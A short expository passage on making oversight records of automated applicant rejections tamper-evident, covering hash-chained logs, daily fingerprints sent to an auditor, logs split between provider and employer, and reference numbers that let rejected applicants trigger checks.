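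Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs among their methods for checking human oversight. A common technique is to put a fingerprint of the previous entry into each new one, so altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. A company that controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards. To prevent this, the employer can send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor, at the end of each day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about applicants, but if someone later changes that day's record, the two will no longer match. Neither measure helps if the software never wrote an entry.

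Dividing the logs between companies offers some protection against missing entries. If the provider keeps the approval record and the employer keeps the mail server's log, neither can hide an unapproved rejection by changing its own log alone. They could still agree to hide one, since a finding that the gate had failed would hurt both. But each rejected applicant has the rejection itself as evidence, which neither company controls. If every rejection carries a reference number, an applicant who complains can give that number to the authority, which can then ask to see the matching approval.
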